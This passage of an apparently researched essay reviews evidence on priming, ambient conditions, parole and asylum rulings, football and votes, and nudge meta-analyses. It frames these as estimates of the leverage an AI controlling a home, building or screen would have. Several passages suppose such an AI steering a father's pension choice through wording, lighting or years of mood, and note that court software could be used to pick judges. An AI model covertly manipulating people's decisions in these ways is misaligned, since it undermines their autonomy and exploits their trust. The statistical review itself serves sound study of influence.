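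These are reasonable criticisms of some replications, though Baumeister and colleagues admit that they can't prove the difference in motivation. The criticisms fit the hostility project less well, since it tested people in laboratories and let each team write its own materials, and it still found almost nothing. Even if the criticisms are right, they suggest that priming would be hard to use as a tool. An effect that needs an attentive participant and a careful experimenter will probably not work on a father who half notices a word on the kitchen screen while he cooks.

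Defenders of priming could still be vindicated, but only if they say in advance when a particular prime works and when it doesn't, and independent teams then find that pattern in large preregistered studies. In 2012 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had given priming a prominent place in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, urged Bargh and other leading researchers to organise rigorous replications. A replication with 400 participants would have had about a 98% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.40, but the collaboration never happened. Bargh later told a journalist that he wouldn't ask graduate students to spend time on stigmatised research, and that he didn't think anyone would believe him if it succeeded.

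### Temperature, scent, music and light

An AI that runs a building controls its heating, air, speakers and lamps, and researchers have tested the effects of all four. Research on temperature started with two theories that predict opposite results. The first is that physical warmth makes people kinder. It became famous through a 2008 experiment in which people who had held something warm were more likely to choose a gift for a friend. The second is that heat makes people irritable and aggressive.

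Lynott, Corker and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of temperature on prosocial and antisocial behaviour*, pooled 80 results from experiments on both theories, with 4,577 participants. They measured effects with g, which is nearly the same as d, and counted kinder behaviour in warmer conditions as positive. The average effect was -0.011. For room temperature, rather than warm or cold objects, it was 0.021, with a margin of error from about -0.12 to 0.16. The researchers suggest that almost any result may have been publishable because there was a theory for each direction.

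The results varied between studies more than chance would explain, so an average near zero doesn't prove that temperature never matters. But the room-temperature studies were generally small, and Lynott and colleagues rate the certainty of their evidence as very low. Equivalence testing is a stronger method, which checks whether the data can rule out an effect large enough to matter. In *Don't sweat it*, Krause, Brandt and colleagues gave people a series of social tasks in cold, comfortable or warm rooms, and used equivalence testing to support their conclusion that temperature had no relevant influence.

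These studies measured behaviors such as helping, sharing, cooperating and retaliating, often in artificial tasks. Lynott and colleagues themselves doubt whether asking laboratory participants to choose a prison sentence is realistic. Research on outdoor temperature and real judges uses court records instead, but it has problems too.

The picture is more favourable for music and scent, at least in shops. Roschk, Loureiro and Breitsohl (2017), in *Calibrating 30 Years of Experimental Research*, combined 66 studies with 15,621 participants. The table gives the average correlations:

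| | Pleasure | Satisfaction | Intentions and spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music, compared with none | .10 | .23 | .13 |
| Scent, compared with none | .09 | .18 | .05 |
| Warm colours, compared with cool ones | .03 (not significant) | -.25 | -.06 (not significant) |

Music and scent both had their largest effects on satisfaction. The last column is the most relevant to leverage, but it combines actual spending with stated intentions, such as plans to buy something or come back. A customer can easily enjoy a pleasant smell, tell a researcher they plan to return, and never do so.

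In the threshold model, the scent figure would raise a 50% chance of buying to about 54%, but that estimate is probably too high. Of the 66 studies, 64 came from academic journals. To check for publication bias, the researchers calculated how many unseen null results would make each average non-significant, but this doesn't correct an average that selective publication has inflated. If the scent effect shrank as much as the median effect in SCORE, the 54% would become about 52%.

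*Pleasant Ambient Scents* is a later meta-analysis of 671 effects. Roschk and Hosseinpour (2019) summarise their results from it in *Delivering an Optimal In-Store Shopping Experience with Scent*. They estimate that a pleasant scent raises spending by 3% on average, though it can also lower it. They predict a 23% rise when every condition is favourable, including a familiar scent that suits the shop and a high share of women among the customers. A shop would welcome even a 3% rise but would struggle to measure it, as the Dutch experiment on music tempo showed.

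*Beauty in the eyes of the beholder* (Oduro and De Nisco, 2024) reviewed 76 articles on lighting, colour, store layout and product display. Product display had the strongest effect on shopping outcomes. It is also the least incidental of the four, because prominent display makes a product easier to find and compare, as choice architecture does. The outcomes were again emotions, intentions and whether people approached or avoided a place.

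The best evidence that a building's atmosphere affects people is about how much they enjoy a shop and, less clearly, how much they spend there. This is weak evidence that atmosphere would affect their choice of pension fund. A customer may be nearly indifferent about buying a candle, and a good mood is a reasonable basis for buying one but not for choosing a pension.

### Brief changes and long ones

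The philosopher Joshua Knobe noticed the same contrast in experiments on people's moral and philosophical judgements. Some experiments change the wording of the case that participants read, while others keep the wording and change the situation, for instance by making the room smell disgusting. Knobe (2021) reports in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations* that 90% of the studies in one replication project replicated successfully, and that most studies of this kind change the wording. Of the situational studies that researchers tried to replicate, almost none replicated.

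Knobe found similar failures elsewhere in psychology. Seeing a faint image of $100 bills did not make people favour capitalism more, and a picture of Rodin's *The Thinker* did not make them more inclined to atheism. Knobe had expected the situational manipulations to work and admits he cannot explain why they didn't. Some of his examples, including the 2018 hostility project, come from the same body of replications that other critics of priming cite, so they are not wholly independent evidence.

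The failure of priming is no reason to dismiss framing effects. In a problem by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people choose between two plans for dealing with a disease that threatens 600 lives. They tend to avoid risk when told how many people will be saved, and to accept it when an equivalent description says how many will die. Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, argues that someone may have a stable intuition about each description, and that the two intuitions may contradict each other, much as a visual illusion persists after one knows the truth. Framing effects therefore don't mean that people's judgements shift with every passing influence. On this view, the AI in the father's kitchen could influence him much more reliably by rewording the risks of the funds than by dimming the lights.

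In *Brief Changes to the Situation Don't Have Much Impact on Judgments* (2024), Knobe considers slow influences that these experiments could have missed. Most of the experiments change someone's state for a few minutes and look for an immediate result. Knobe suspects that certain emotions helped lead to an interest in philosophy, but doubts that a random person who had those emotions for a day would start philosophising. If emotions matter here, they may do so by shaping a person over twenty years.

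This is a conjecture, and Knobe says it is unclear how anyone could test it. People with different temperaments hold different views, but that doesn't show that temperament caused the views. Still, an AI that runs a home could keep it gloomy or cheerful for years, and no five-minute experiment reproduces that. If that gradually made the father more anxious, he might become more cautious with money in general. But it would be a slow and imprecise way to get him to pick a particular fund.

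## Do irrelevant details sway judges and voters?

Most of the priming and temperature experiments used artificial tasks with little at stake. Judges and voters make serious decisions, and courts and election offices keep records of them. If the strong claim is right and trivial details reliably steer important decisions, the effect should show up in those records. But researchers can't randomly assign a judge's lunch or the weather, so they have to find a detail that varies by accident and check that nothing else varies with it.

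### Parole before and after lunch

In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) studied 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges who headed parole boards. Most prisoners wanted parole, and the rest wanted a change in the terms of their parole or imprisonment. A judge heard between 14 and 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and stopped for a late-morning snack and for lunch. At the start of the day, about 65% of prisoners got what they asked for. The share fell to nearly zero by the first break, returned to about 65% after it, and then fell again in the same way.

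The fall also appeared among prisoners who had similar records. Of men with a rehabilitation plan and no earlier prison term, between 52% and 63% succeeded if their case was among the first three of a session, depending on how long they had served. Between 9% and 27% succeeded if it was among the last three.

Danziger and colleagues suggested that making one decision after another tires judges, who then take the easier option of leaving the prisoner where he is. Refusing did seem easier. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average, compared with 5.2 for unfavourable ones, and their written verdicts were almost twice as long. The judges rested and ate at the same time, so the data can't separate hunger from fatigue, and the researchers measured neither. The study still became famous as proof that hungry judges are harsh.

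Taken at face value, the result would give huge leverage to whoever schedules the hearings. In *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, Glöckner (2016) calculated that a fall from 65% to 5% is equivalent to a d of 1.96, nearly twice the effect of automatic pension enrolment. Twenty-three laboratories tested whether mentally tiring tasks weaken people's self-control and found a d of 0.04. A morning of parole hearings is probably more tiring than a laboratory task, but its effect would have to be about fifty times as large to explain the fall.

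### How a fair judge could produce the same pattern

Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied in 2011 that the order of cases was not random. People involved in the hearings, including a judge, had told them that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in each session. These prisoners are less likely to get parole, so even a judge who never tired would approve fewer requests towards the end of a session. Danziger and colleagues answered that the decline remained when they accounted for whether prisoners had lawyers. But as Glöckner points out, they did not report whether the decline was as steep.

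Glöckner's own objection is about when judges stop for a break. An unbiased judge might hear cases in random order and approve 36% of them. If she wants to eat at about a certain time, she won't start a case that looks too long to finish before then. Approvals take longer than refusals, so she is more likely to put off cases she would have approved.

In one version of the simulation, when five minutes remain, only 12% of the cases she would approve are short enough to fit, compared with 46% of those she would refuse. The approval rate among the cases she can still hear is then

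$$\frac{0.36 \times 0.12}{0.36 \times 0.12 + 0.64 \times 0.46} \approx 0.13$$

So her approval rate drops from 36% to 13% even though she has treated every prisoner fairly. After the break, she starts with the long case she put off, which pushes the rate at the start of the next session above 36%. Sessions also vary in length, so the data for later positions on the graph come disproportionately from sessions full of quick refusals.

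The simulation shows that a stopping rule can create the pattern, but it may exaggerate the rule's effect. The figures of 12% and 46% correspond to a standard deviation of about two minutes in the length of each kind of case. The standard deviation in the real hearings was about five minutes, so long refusals and short approvals were common. With a five-minute standard deviation, the same calculation gives an approval rate of about 27% instead of 13%.

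The judge also needs some idea of how long the next case will take. Danziger and colleagues say judges knew nothing about upcoming cases, while Glöckner thinks they could have guessed from a thick file or a familiar lawyer. The pattern disappeared when the simulated judge had no foresight. A weaker version, with a drop of roughly 15%, returned once Glöckner let each ruling depend slightly on the one before and left out the last 5% of cases in each session, as Danziger and colleagues had done for their graph.

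### A second set of parole rulings

Two of the original researchers returned to the same parole system with new data. Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, analysed 804 rulings from 2005, 2006 and 2008, this time including the cases at the end of each session. Approvals fell from about 60% to around 30%. When they compared similar prisoners before the same judge, each later place on the list lowered the chance of parole by 1.38 percentage points.

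That effect is much smaller than it looks in the famous graph. Sessions were short, and the typical case came fourth or fifth. Moving a prisoner from first place to fifth would lower their chances by about 5.5 points, equivalent to a shift of only about 0.14 standard deviations in the threshold model.

Meier and colleagues tested both objections. Prisoners heard later were indeed less likely to have a lawyer, and prisoners with lawyers had an 18-point higher chance of parole. But approvals declined with position both for prisoners with lawyers and for those without. If judges were saving long cases for after the break, early cases should have been longer, but case length hardly changed with position. The decline shrank but did not disappear when the researchers removed the first three or the last three cases of each session.

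This is reasonable evidence that a prisoner's place in the queue matters somewhat, though it doesn't come from an independent team. The researchers also promised the courts not to distribute the data, so it is hard for others to check. They excluded about two-thirds of the 2,360 cases they started with, including 779 that judges had postponed for administrative reasons. Postponements became more common later in a session, but counting them as refusals did not change the results much.

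Evidence from other settings is mixed. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* reports fatigue effects among credit officers at a bank, where an electronic system assigned the cases and the officers could not choose their order. But Meier and colleagues cite a study in which asylum judges with up to five cases a day were less likely to grant asylum to the earlier applicants, which fatigue can't easily explain.

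Even a few percentage points can matter a great deal to the prisoner. Meier and colleagues used the order of cases to estimate how parole affects people afterwards, and found that each place further down the list raised the chance of a return to prison by about one percentage point. If they are right, a scheduling accident can affect someone's life years later.

### Hot days and asylum

Anthony Heyes and Soodeh Saberian reported in 2019 that American immigration judges granted asylum less often on hot days. In about 207,000 cases from 2000 to 2004, a 10°F (5.6°C) rise in outdoor temperature was associated with a 1.075 percentage point drop in the grant rate. The average grant rate was about 16%, so this was a relative fall of 6.55%. The result was surprising because the judges worked in air-conditioned buildings.

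Spamann (2022), in *Comment on "Temperature and Decisions"*, found several mistakes in that paper's data. The data matched the court in Arlington, Virginia, with the weather of Arlington, Texas. The weather readings ran from 6 am to 4 pm Greenwich time, which is the middle of the night to late morning in much of the United States. The data also counted withdrawn or abandoned applications, 27% of the total, as refusals by the judge. Spamann corrected these errors and extended the data to cover 1990 to 2019.

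| Asylum cases | Change in grants per 10°F, in points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–04, original | -1.07 | ±0.5 |
| 2000–04, Spamann's corrections | -0.39 | ±0.7 |
| 2000–04, Heyes and Saberian's reply, without Chinese applicants | -0.97 | ±0.9 |
| 1990–2019 | +0.30 | ±0.3 |
| 1990–2019, without Chinese applicants | +0.29 | ±0.3 |

In the longer period, the estimated effect changed sign, but this doesn't mean that heat makes judges generous. Hot days tend to follow one another, and when Spamann allowed for that, plausible effects ranged from just below zero to 0.82. That range still excludes a fall as large as the one first reported.

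Heyes and Saberian accepted some of the corrections but recovered nearly their original figure by excluding Chinese applicants, who made up about a quarter of the cases. They argued that many of these applicants came under a special rule for people fleeing forced population control, with different criteria and clearer evidence. If judges had less discretion in these cases, heat would have less chance to affect their decisions. They also conceded that Spamann had convincingly shown that the result does not extend to other decades.

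*Opinion on the Replication Debate over Heyes and Saberian (2019)* (Roodman, 2025) reviews the exchange as a judge might and sides with Spamann. The argument for leaving out Chinese applicants fails because judges plainly did use discretion in their cases. In one immigration court, one judge never granted asylum to a Chinese applicant while another did so 90% of the time. When Roodman ran Heyes and Saberian's analysis on Chinese applicants alone, hotter days were associated with *more* grants, although temperature should have had no effect if judges lacked discretion.

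Heyes and Saberian also reported that the California parole board released fewer prisoners on hot days. Their corrected estimate for 2012 to 2015 was that the release rate fell 3.6 percentage points for each 10°F rise in temperature. Roodman obtained the data for 2016 to 2019, in which the fall was 0.4 points, with a margin of error of about 1.5. He concludes that publication bias or similar selection, perhaps unintended, produced the original findings.

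Results from other courts are mixed. A study of Texas found that judges dismissed fewer cases on days above 90°F and gave longer sentences and higher fines, and one of India found more convictions in hot weather. Roodman summarises both but did not re-analyse them. A study of criminal courts in New South Wales, Australia, found essentially no effect. Spamann also found essentially none in some 470,000 American federal sentencing decisions, where 10°F changed the chance of prison by 0.12 percentage points, with a plausible range from -0.16 to 0.35. Heat may still matter in some courts, perhaps those with poor cooling, but the best-known evidence for it has not held up.

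### Football and sentences

Football results make a better natural experiment than lunch breaks, because they can't change the facts of a case and courts usually set hearing dates long before the game. Chen and Loecher looked at 22,000 asylum decisions made on Mondays after the local National Football League (NFL) team had played. Judges granted asylum 1.3 to 1.9 percentage points more often after a win than after a loss, depending on the method, against an average grant rate of 39%. The lower figure is an effect of only about 0.03 standard deviations.

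The difference seems to come from defeats. Compared with Mondays when there had been no game, grants fell by 1.4 points after a loss and barely changed after a win. Compared with all other results, they fell by 2.5 points after the team lost a game it was expected to win. In federal criminal courts, Chen and Loecher found that prison sentences were 0.6 points less frequent after a win. According to the published version, this effect appears only among judges born in the team's home state, as one would expect if it works through the judge's own mood.

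But most of the win-or-loss estimates for asylum pass only a lenient test of statistical significance, which gives a false positive one time in ten when there is no effect. The paper also examines wins, losses, upsets, close games, weather, lawyers and two kinds of court, so some of its results could easily be due to chance. Its weather findings are another reason for caution, because Chen and Loecher report that bad weather lowers asylum grants too, while Spamann tested rain, wind and cloud along with temperature and found no clear effect of any of them. Spamann had co-written a 2014 paper with Chen that reported the link between football and asylum. In his 2022 comment, he doesn't discuss football but advises readers to treat reports of such influences "with circumspection".

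The more dramatic football result comes from Eren and Mocan's *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles* (2018), a study of the sentences given to first-time offenders aged 10 to 17 in Louisiana between 1996 and 2012. When the Louisiana State University (LSU) team lost a game that bookmakers expected it to win, judges gave longer sentences during the following week. Chen and Loecher put the increase at about 6.4%. In the working paper, it was about 35 days on an average of 513, including time on probation, according to ABA Journal's *Louisiana juveniles got longer sentences after unexpected LSU football losses, study finds*. The increase was larger when the judge had attended LSU, and it fell mainly on black defendants.

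Eren and Mocan ran sensible checks and found no effect from upset defeats of other well-known college teams or from games that LSU played the week *after* the sentence. The study was also fairly broad, with 207 judges, about a third of them LSU graduates, according to Splinter's *These economists found that unexpected LSU losses could mean longer sentences*. But all the young people sentenced after the same defeat share that week's other circumstances, such as a violent crime in the news. The strength of the evidence therefore depends more on the number of upset defeats than on the number of judges or sentences, and a team seldom loses games it is expected to win.

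Chen and Loecher used the same method as Eren and Mocan so that each study could be checked against the other, and both found harsher decisions after upset losses. The effect lasted all week in Louisiana but had almost vanished by Tuesday in the asylum courts. No independent team appears to have repeated either study, so the football effect has not had the kind of scrutiny under which the temperature effect did not hold up.

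### Sharks, football and votes

In July 1916, sharks killed four people in New Jersey, and tourists fled the beaches. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels found that President Woodrow Wilson's vote share that November was about 3 percentage points lower than expected in the beach counties. They took this as a sign that voters punish leaders for misfortunes no leader could prevent. But the attacks were not exactly a trivial detail, because the resorts lost much of their summer income, which gave voters a real grievance even though Wilson was the wrong person to blame.

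In 2018, Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall re-examined the claim using data on fatal shark attacks across the United States and presidential elections from 1872 to 2012. They found little evidence that attacks reduced the vote for the president's party. They also found that the New Jersey result depended on choices such as which counties to include and how to measure the expected vote. Achen and Bartels defended their analysis, but one summer in one state is weak evidence for a general rule, and the wider data don't support it.

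College football seemed to offer a cleaner test, since the result of a game is no reason to vote for or against a governor. In 2010 Andrew Healy, Neil Malhotra and Cecilia Mo reported that a win by the local team in the ten days before an election added about 1.6 percentage points to the incumbent party's vote share. The study covered elections for president, senator and governor, as Eren and Mocan note. An effect of that size could decide a close race.

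In 2015, Fowler and Pablo Montagnes tested what else should be true if college football really moved votes, and the predictions failed. The effect was stronger where people cared less about college football, it didn't weaken when the current office-holder wasn't running, and it was just as strong elsewhere in the state as in the team's home county. Professional games, which are more popular, had no effect. The original study had followed good practice, so Fowler and Montagnes concluded that its result was probably due to chance.

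In 2023, Matthew Graham, Gregory Huber, Malhotra and Mo published a preregistered re-analysis with additional data, which gave weaker support for the effect than the 2010 paper did. The two sides still disagree about how to interpret it. The original estimate of 1.6 points is probably too high, and the true effect may be zero.

### Are close cases more vulnerable?

Chen and Loecher found that football affected mainly asylum applicants without a lawyer. Their chances of getting asylum were 2.7 to 3.7 percentage points higher after a win, depending on the method. For applicants with a lawyer, the increase was 0.6 points and not statistically significant. Chen and Loecher suggest that judges are closer to indifferent about people without lawyers, or that a lawyer makes the judge pay more attention to the case.

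Either could be right, but a low chance of success doesn't by itself make a case close. Applicants with lawyers were about 19 percentage points more likely to get asylum, so those without lawyers were further from an even chance. In the threshold model, the same push should therefore have changed the outcome in slightly fewer of their cases. For football to change more of them, judges must have been unusually undecided about these applicants, or the result must have affected judges more strongly in these cases. The estimate also comes from only 2,224 decisions, and the contrast between the two groups passes only the lenient test.

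Researchers need a way to identify close cases that doesn't depend on the effect they are trying to explain. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* treats a judge as indifferent when irrelevant factors have more influence and the facts of the case have less. By that definition, irrelevant factors necessarily matter most when judges are indifferent. A better measure, which the article also suggests, is how well a computer can predict the decision before the judge hears the case. If a judge's rulings are predictable that early, the hearing may do little to change them. But predictability doesn't identify close cases either, since a predictable judge may have firm views or may habitually refuse when in doubt.

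The parole data don't show whether a prisoner's place in the queue matters only in close cases. Meier and colleagues found that it mattered more for prisoners with more previous prison terms, longer sentences and worse behaviour. Some of these may have been borderline cases, but others may have been easy for a tired judge to refuse. Nobody has shown which cases were close, and someone who wanted to exploit the effect would need to know that.

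The remaining effects are also small compared with the effect of which judge decides. A prisoner who moves from first to fifth in the queue loses perhaps 5 or 6 points, and an asylum applicant whose judge's team has lost may lose 1 or 2. Spamann reports a gap of more than 20 points between immigration judges at the 25th and 75th percentiles of leniency, even after adjusting for differences in their cases. Someone who controlled a court's software could therefore gain far more by choosing the judge than by changing the temperature or the order of the list. Louisiana's juvenile courts guard against this by having a computer randomly assign cases to judges every day, in a draw open to the public.

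## How large is the average effect of a nudge?

Unlike most of the details in the priming and courtroom studies, nudges change how the options themselves are presented. An AI that set the order, wording and default on a screen would be nudging people all the time, so the average effect of a nudge seems like a natural first estimate of its leverage. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on nudges, but estimates of the average effect range from about zero to almost half a standard deviation, and several of those estimates come from the same data.

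In 2022 the psychologist Stephanie Mertens and three colleagues pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and got an average d of 0.43. In the threshold model, a nudge of that size would raise the chance of a decision from 50% to 67%. Mertens's team also calculated that the average would fall to 0.31 if publication bias was moderate and to 0.08 if it was severe, but gave the uncorrected figure as their main result.

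Two other teams soon reanalysed the data. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, put the average at 0.04, or 0.11 when they kept only the most precise estimate from each study. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three corrections, and none gave an average above 0.08. A later reanalysis by Cai, Pernoud and Xu (2026), in *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?*, gave a higher but much less certain average.

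| Reanalysis of the Mertens data | Average d | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Maier and colleagues, all estimates | 0.04 | 0.00 to 0.14 |
| Maier and colleagues, most precise estimates | 0.11 | 0.00 to 0.24 |
| Szaszi and colleagues, selection model | -0.01 | -0.05 to 0.03 |
| Szaszi and colleagues, studies with enough participants | 0.07 | 0.01 to 0.13 |
| Szaszi and colleagues, filling in missing studies by symmetry | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.14 |
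| Cai and colleagues, selection model that allows for p-hacking | 0.17 | -0.08 to 0.43 |

### How a selection model corrects for missing studies

Suppose 1,000 teams each test a nudge on 200 people, half of them in a control group, and every nudge has a true effect of d = 0.1. By chance, about 105 teams get a positive, statistically significant result. Their results average about 0.35, because a study this small reaches significance only if it overestimates the effect. Suppose journals publish all of these studies and one in twelve of the other 895, roughly the rate Cai and colleagues estimate for nudge studies. The published studies then average about 0.23, more than twice the true effect.

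A selection model uses the published studies to estimate how much less likely non-significant results are to be published, then corrects the average. The estimate comes partly from comparing how many results fall just above and just below the significance threshold, since without selection the numbers shouldn't change abruptly there. If non-significant results are twelve times less likely to be published, the model counts each published one twelve times, and the average returns to 0.1.

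Real nudges also differ in their true effects. The usual model assumes that these effects follow a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation τ. If a study has a standard error of s, the chance that it yields an estimate x, given that a journal published it, is then

$$f(x \mid s) = \frac{p(x/s)\;\varphi(x;\,\mu,\,\tau^2+s^2)}{\int p(u/s)\;\varphi(u;\,\mu,\,\tau^2+s^2)\,du}$$

Here φ is the height of a normal curve with the given mean and variance, and p is the chance of publication, which jumps at the significance threshold. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. A computer searches for the values of μ, τ and p that make the published results most probable.

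This works well when journals have published at least some results of every kind. But they have published very few clearly negative nudge results, so the model has few to count twelve times. Its estimate of how many negative results are missing therefore depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

Maier and colleagues combined selection models with models that test whether small studies report larger effects than big ones and that estimate what an extremely large study would find. They averaged the models, giving more weight to those that predicted the data better.

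### A few strong nudges among many weak ones

The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack argues in *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (Replication Index, 2026) that the near-zero averages come from assuming a normal curve. In the Mertens data, 91% of the estimates are positive. Most are close to zero and a few are very large, so they look like the right half of a normal curve centred near zero. A model that assumes a normal curve adds the missing left half, which implies that researchers found many negative effects and never published them. But the published results would look much the same if few nudges backfired, most did almost nothing and a small number worked very well. The average would then be above zero.

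Bakdash and Marusich (2022), in *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means*, interpreted the same sharp drop near zero as a sign that unfavourable results had gone unpublished. They are probably at least partly right. If most nudges did almost nothing, chance would push many estimates slightly below zero, but only 9% of the estimates are negative. Schimmack accepts that some negative results may be missing, and the average depends on how many.

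DellaVigna and Linos, two economists who compared government trials of nudges with academic ones, also found the normal curve too restrictive. When they corrected a smaller set of academic trials with a more flexible curve, they still found an average effect of about 3 percentage points, with a wide margin of error. This makes an average of exactly zero less convincing, but it doesn't support the estimate of 0.43.

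Schimmack's other objection is about how much nudges vary. When he reran the 2022 models, the standard deviation of the true effects was 0.3 in one and 0.5 in the other. With that much variation, many nudges could have substantial effects even if the average were zero. The average of only the positive effects in each distribution was 0.26 and 0.44 by his calculation.

The second figure almost matches the original 0.43, but this means little because any wide curve has a sizeable average on its positive side, even if its overall average is zero. Someone would get an average effect of 0.44 only if they knew in advance which nudges would work.

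There is better evidence that many of the individual results are real. Schimmack estimates that about 6% (range 2% to 25%) of the significant positive findings are false, and that 72% would be significant again in an exact replication. *A frequentist local false discovery rate* (2025) applies a stricter threshold, meant to keep false findings to about one in ten, and 202 of the 261 significant results pass it.

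Both calculations may overestimate the average effect if researchers adjusted their analyses until the results became significant, a practice known as p-hacking. Cai and colleagues found a suspicious cluster of results just above the significance threshold. Still, the evidence for nudges is much stronger than the evidence for social priming, where none of 52 replications by independent teams succeeded.

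Some of the variation comes from how researchers measured the effects. The largest effect in the Mertens data is from a university cafeteria that served a pasta dish at the same price every day but made the portion 50% larger on some days. The effect on how much pasta people ate was d = 3.08, larger than the effect of the coin in the phone booth. But everyone who finished a plate of a given size had eaten the same amount, so the amounts varied very little within each group. Because d divides the difference between groups by that variation, it was very large. Schimmack points out that for the calories in the whole meal, d was about 0.80. Larger portions did make people eat more, but much of the 3.08 came from the choice of measure.

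### What does the average mean?

The cafeteria study also raises the question of what counts as a nudge. Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn of the blog Data Colada contacted the study's authors for *Meaningless Means #1* (2022). One of them, Barbara Rolls, replied that the study had involved no nudging.

Data Colada argues that an average over such different interventions has no clear meaning, even within one category. The reminders in the Mertens data include a "dish of the day" label on a vegetarian option in Denmark, which 4 of 37 students chose with the label and 7 of 47 chose without it. They also include text messages that told teenagers when to go to bed. The messages had no significant effect across all 46 teenagers, but a large effect (d = 1.18) on the 20 who were white. The meta-analysis included only that subgroup's result, because Mertens's team asked the original researchers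 for the missing figures and got no reply.

Even the sign of an effect can be arbitrary. In one experiment, people were less likely to choose a vegetarian dish when the menu listed those dishes in a separate section. In their meta-analysis, Mertens's team counted this as a nudge that backfired (d = -0.24). But the experimenters had suspected that a separate section would put people off, so the result could equally count as a success. Both versions of the menu affected what people ordered, and a firm that wanted to sell more steak could use the separate section.

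Data Colada also doubts that the true average could be zero, because large effects such as those of defaults would then need equally large effects in the opposite direction to cancel them out. The doubt is strongest for financial decisions, where Maier and colleagues estimated an average of 0.00 and found no evidence that effects varied between studies. If so, neither preselecting a car insurance policy nor reminding borrowers of a promise to repay a loan would have any effect. That is hard to believe, given how much automatic enrolment has raised participation in retirement plans.

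In Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, Maier and colleagues agree that the nudges are very different and say that they would now put "No Overall Evidence" in their title. They defend the average as a way to judge surprising results from small studies. If a study with a standard error of s reports an effect x, a better estimate of the true effect is

$$w x + (1-w)\mu, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}$$

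The bedtime study had only 20 teenagers, so the standard error of its result is about 0.5. For reminders and similar nudges, Maier and colleagues estimate an average effect (μ) of 0.005 and a standard deviation of true effects (τ) of 0.117. The study's own result therefore gets only about 5% of the weight, and its estimated effect falls from 1.18 to 0.07. It makes sense to distrust such a small study, but the figure of 0.07 depends on the assumption that other reminders are a fair guide to this one, which Data Colada disputes.

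Narrower reviews avoid some of this problem. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* covers 89 studies that tried to improve health by telling people how others behave. The average effect was small, and it disappeared after correction for publication bias. Results still varied a lot between studies, and neither the kind of message nor the audience explained why.

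### Government trials with no missing results

The best way to deal with unpublished studies is to find them. For *RCTs to Scale* (2020), DellaVigna and Linos obtained the results of every trial that two American "nudge units" had run since 2015. These teams use behavioural research to improve government services. In one trial, they sent military personnel a letter encouraging them to rejoin a retirement savings plan, and in another a city sent residents a postcard about repairing their homes. DellaVigna and Linos excluded trials that did not fit the comparison, such as those with financial incentives, and compared the rest with trials from academic journals.

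| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| Nudges tested | 74 | 243 |
| People | about 505,000 | over 23 million |
| Median number of people who received each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Effect a typical trial had an 80% chance of detecting | 6.3 points | 0.8 points |
| People who acted without a nudge | 26.0% | 17.2% |
| Average effect of a nudge | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |

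In the threshold model, these average effects correspond to pushes of about 0.25 and 0.05 standard deviations. An effect of 1.4 percentage points means that about 140 of every ten thousand people act differently. This is good evidence for the weak claim about leverage, at least for letters and emails from a government.

The academic trials were often too small to detect an effect of 1.4 points, and a trial that small reaches significance only if its measured effect is much larger. DellaVigna and Linos found over four times as many academic papers whose best result narrowly reached significance as papers whose best result narrowly missed it. They estimated that papers without a significant result had about a one in ten chance of being published. The academic trials large enough to detect small effects had an average effect of about 1 point, close to the government figure.

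The nudges also differed. Academics more often spoke to people in person or changed how the options were set out, while the nudge units mostly sent letters and emails. In the working paper, DellaVigna and Linos wrote that publication bias, made worse by small samples, could account for the whole gap. In the version published in 2022, they put its share at about 70% and attributed most of the rest to differences between the nudges. Having academics involved made no clear difference, since government trials they helped to run had an average effect of about 1 point.

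Some of the academic results should not have been in the comparison. In *Meaningless Means #2* (2022), Data Colada traced the three largest effects to one study in a Swedish supermarket, where someone dressed as an employee talked to shoppers about organic bananas. Telling shoppers that organic bananas cost no more than other bananas seemed to raise the organic share of banana sales from 25% to 76%. But the 25% came from the previous week's sales, not from a randomly chosen control group.

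The fourth-largest effect came from a paper by Brian Wansink, whose university had found him guilty of falsifying data. The seventh-largest came from comparing schools that had both nudges and a professional chef with schools that had neither. About 22 of the 27 points were due to a difference between the schools that existed before the experiment, which the comparison didn't adjust for.

Removing the banana study lowers the academic average from 8.7 to 6.4 points, which closes almost a third of the gap with the government trials. DellaVigna and Linos then checked the 37 largest of the 74 academic effects and found only one more that might need to be removed. They replied that 6.4 points is still well above the government trials' 1.4, which is true, but the drop also means that the original gap was partly due to bad data, as well as to publication bias and weaker nudges.

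DellaVigna and Linos consider the government average of 1.4 points a likely lower bound for what behavioural science can achieve. The units could rarely change a default, and the average leaves out the one trial that did. People who know the academic research may still expect too much from ordinary nudges. When DellaVigna and Linos asked researchers and others to predict the government result, the median guess was 4 points, while people who worked with nudges guessed about 2.

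### Larger reviews since 2022

Later reviews have pooled far more studies, but they haven't settled what the average is. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) combined 838 effects from 269 meta-analyses covering more than 9 million people. The average effect was 0.17 before correction for publication bias and 0.06 (range 0.04 to 0.08) after it. The review also includes financial incentives and training, so these averages aren't for nudges alone.

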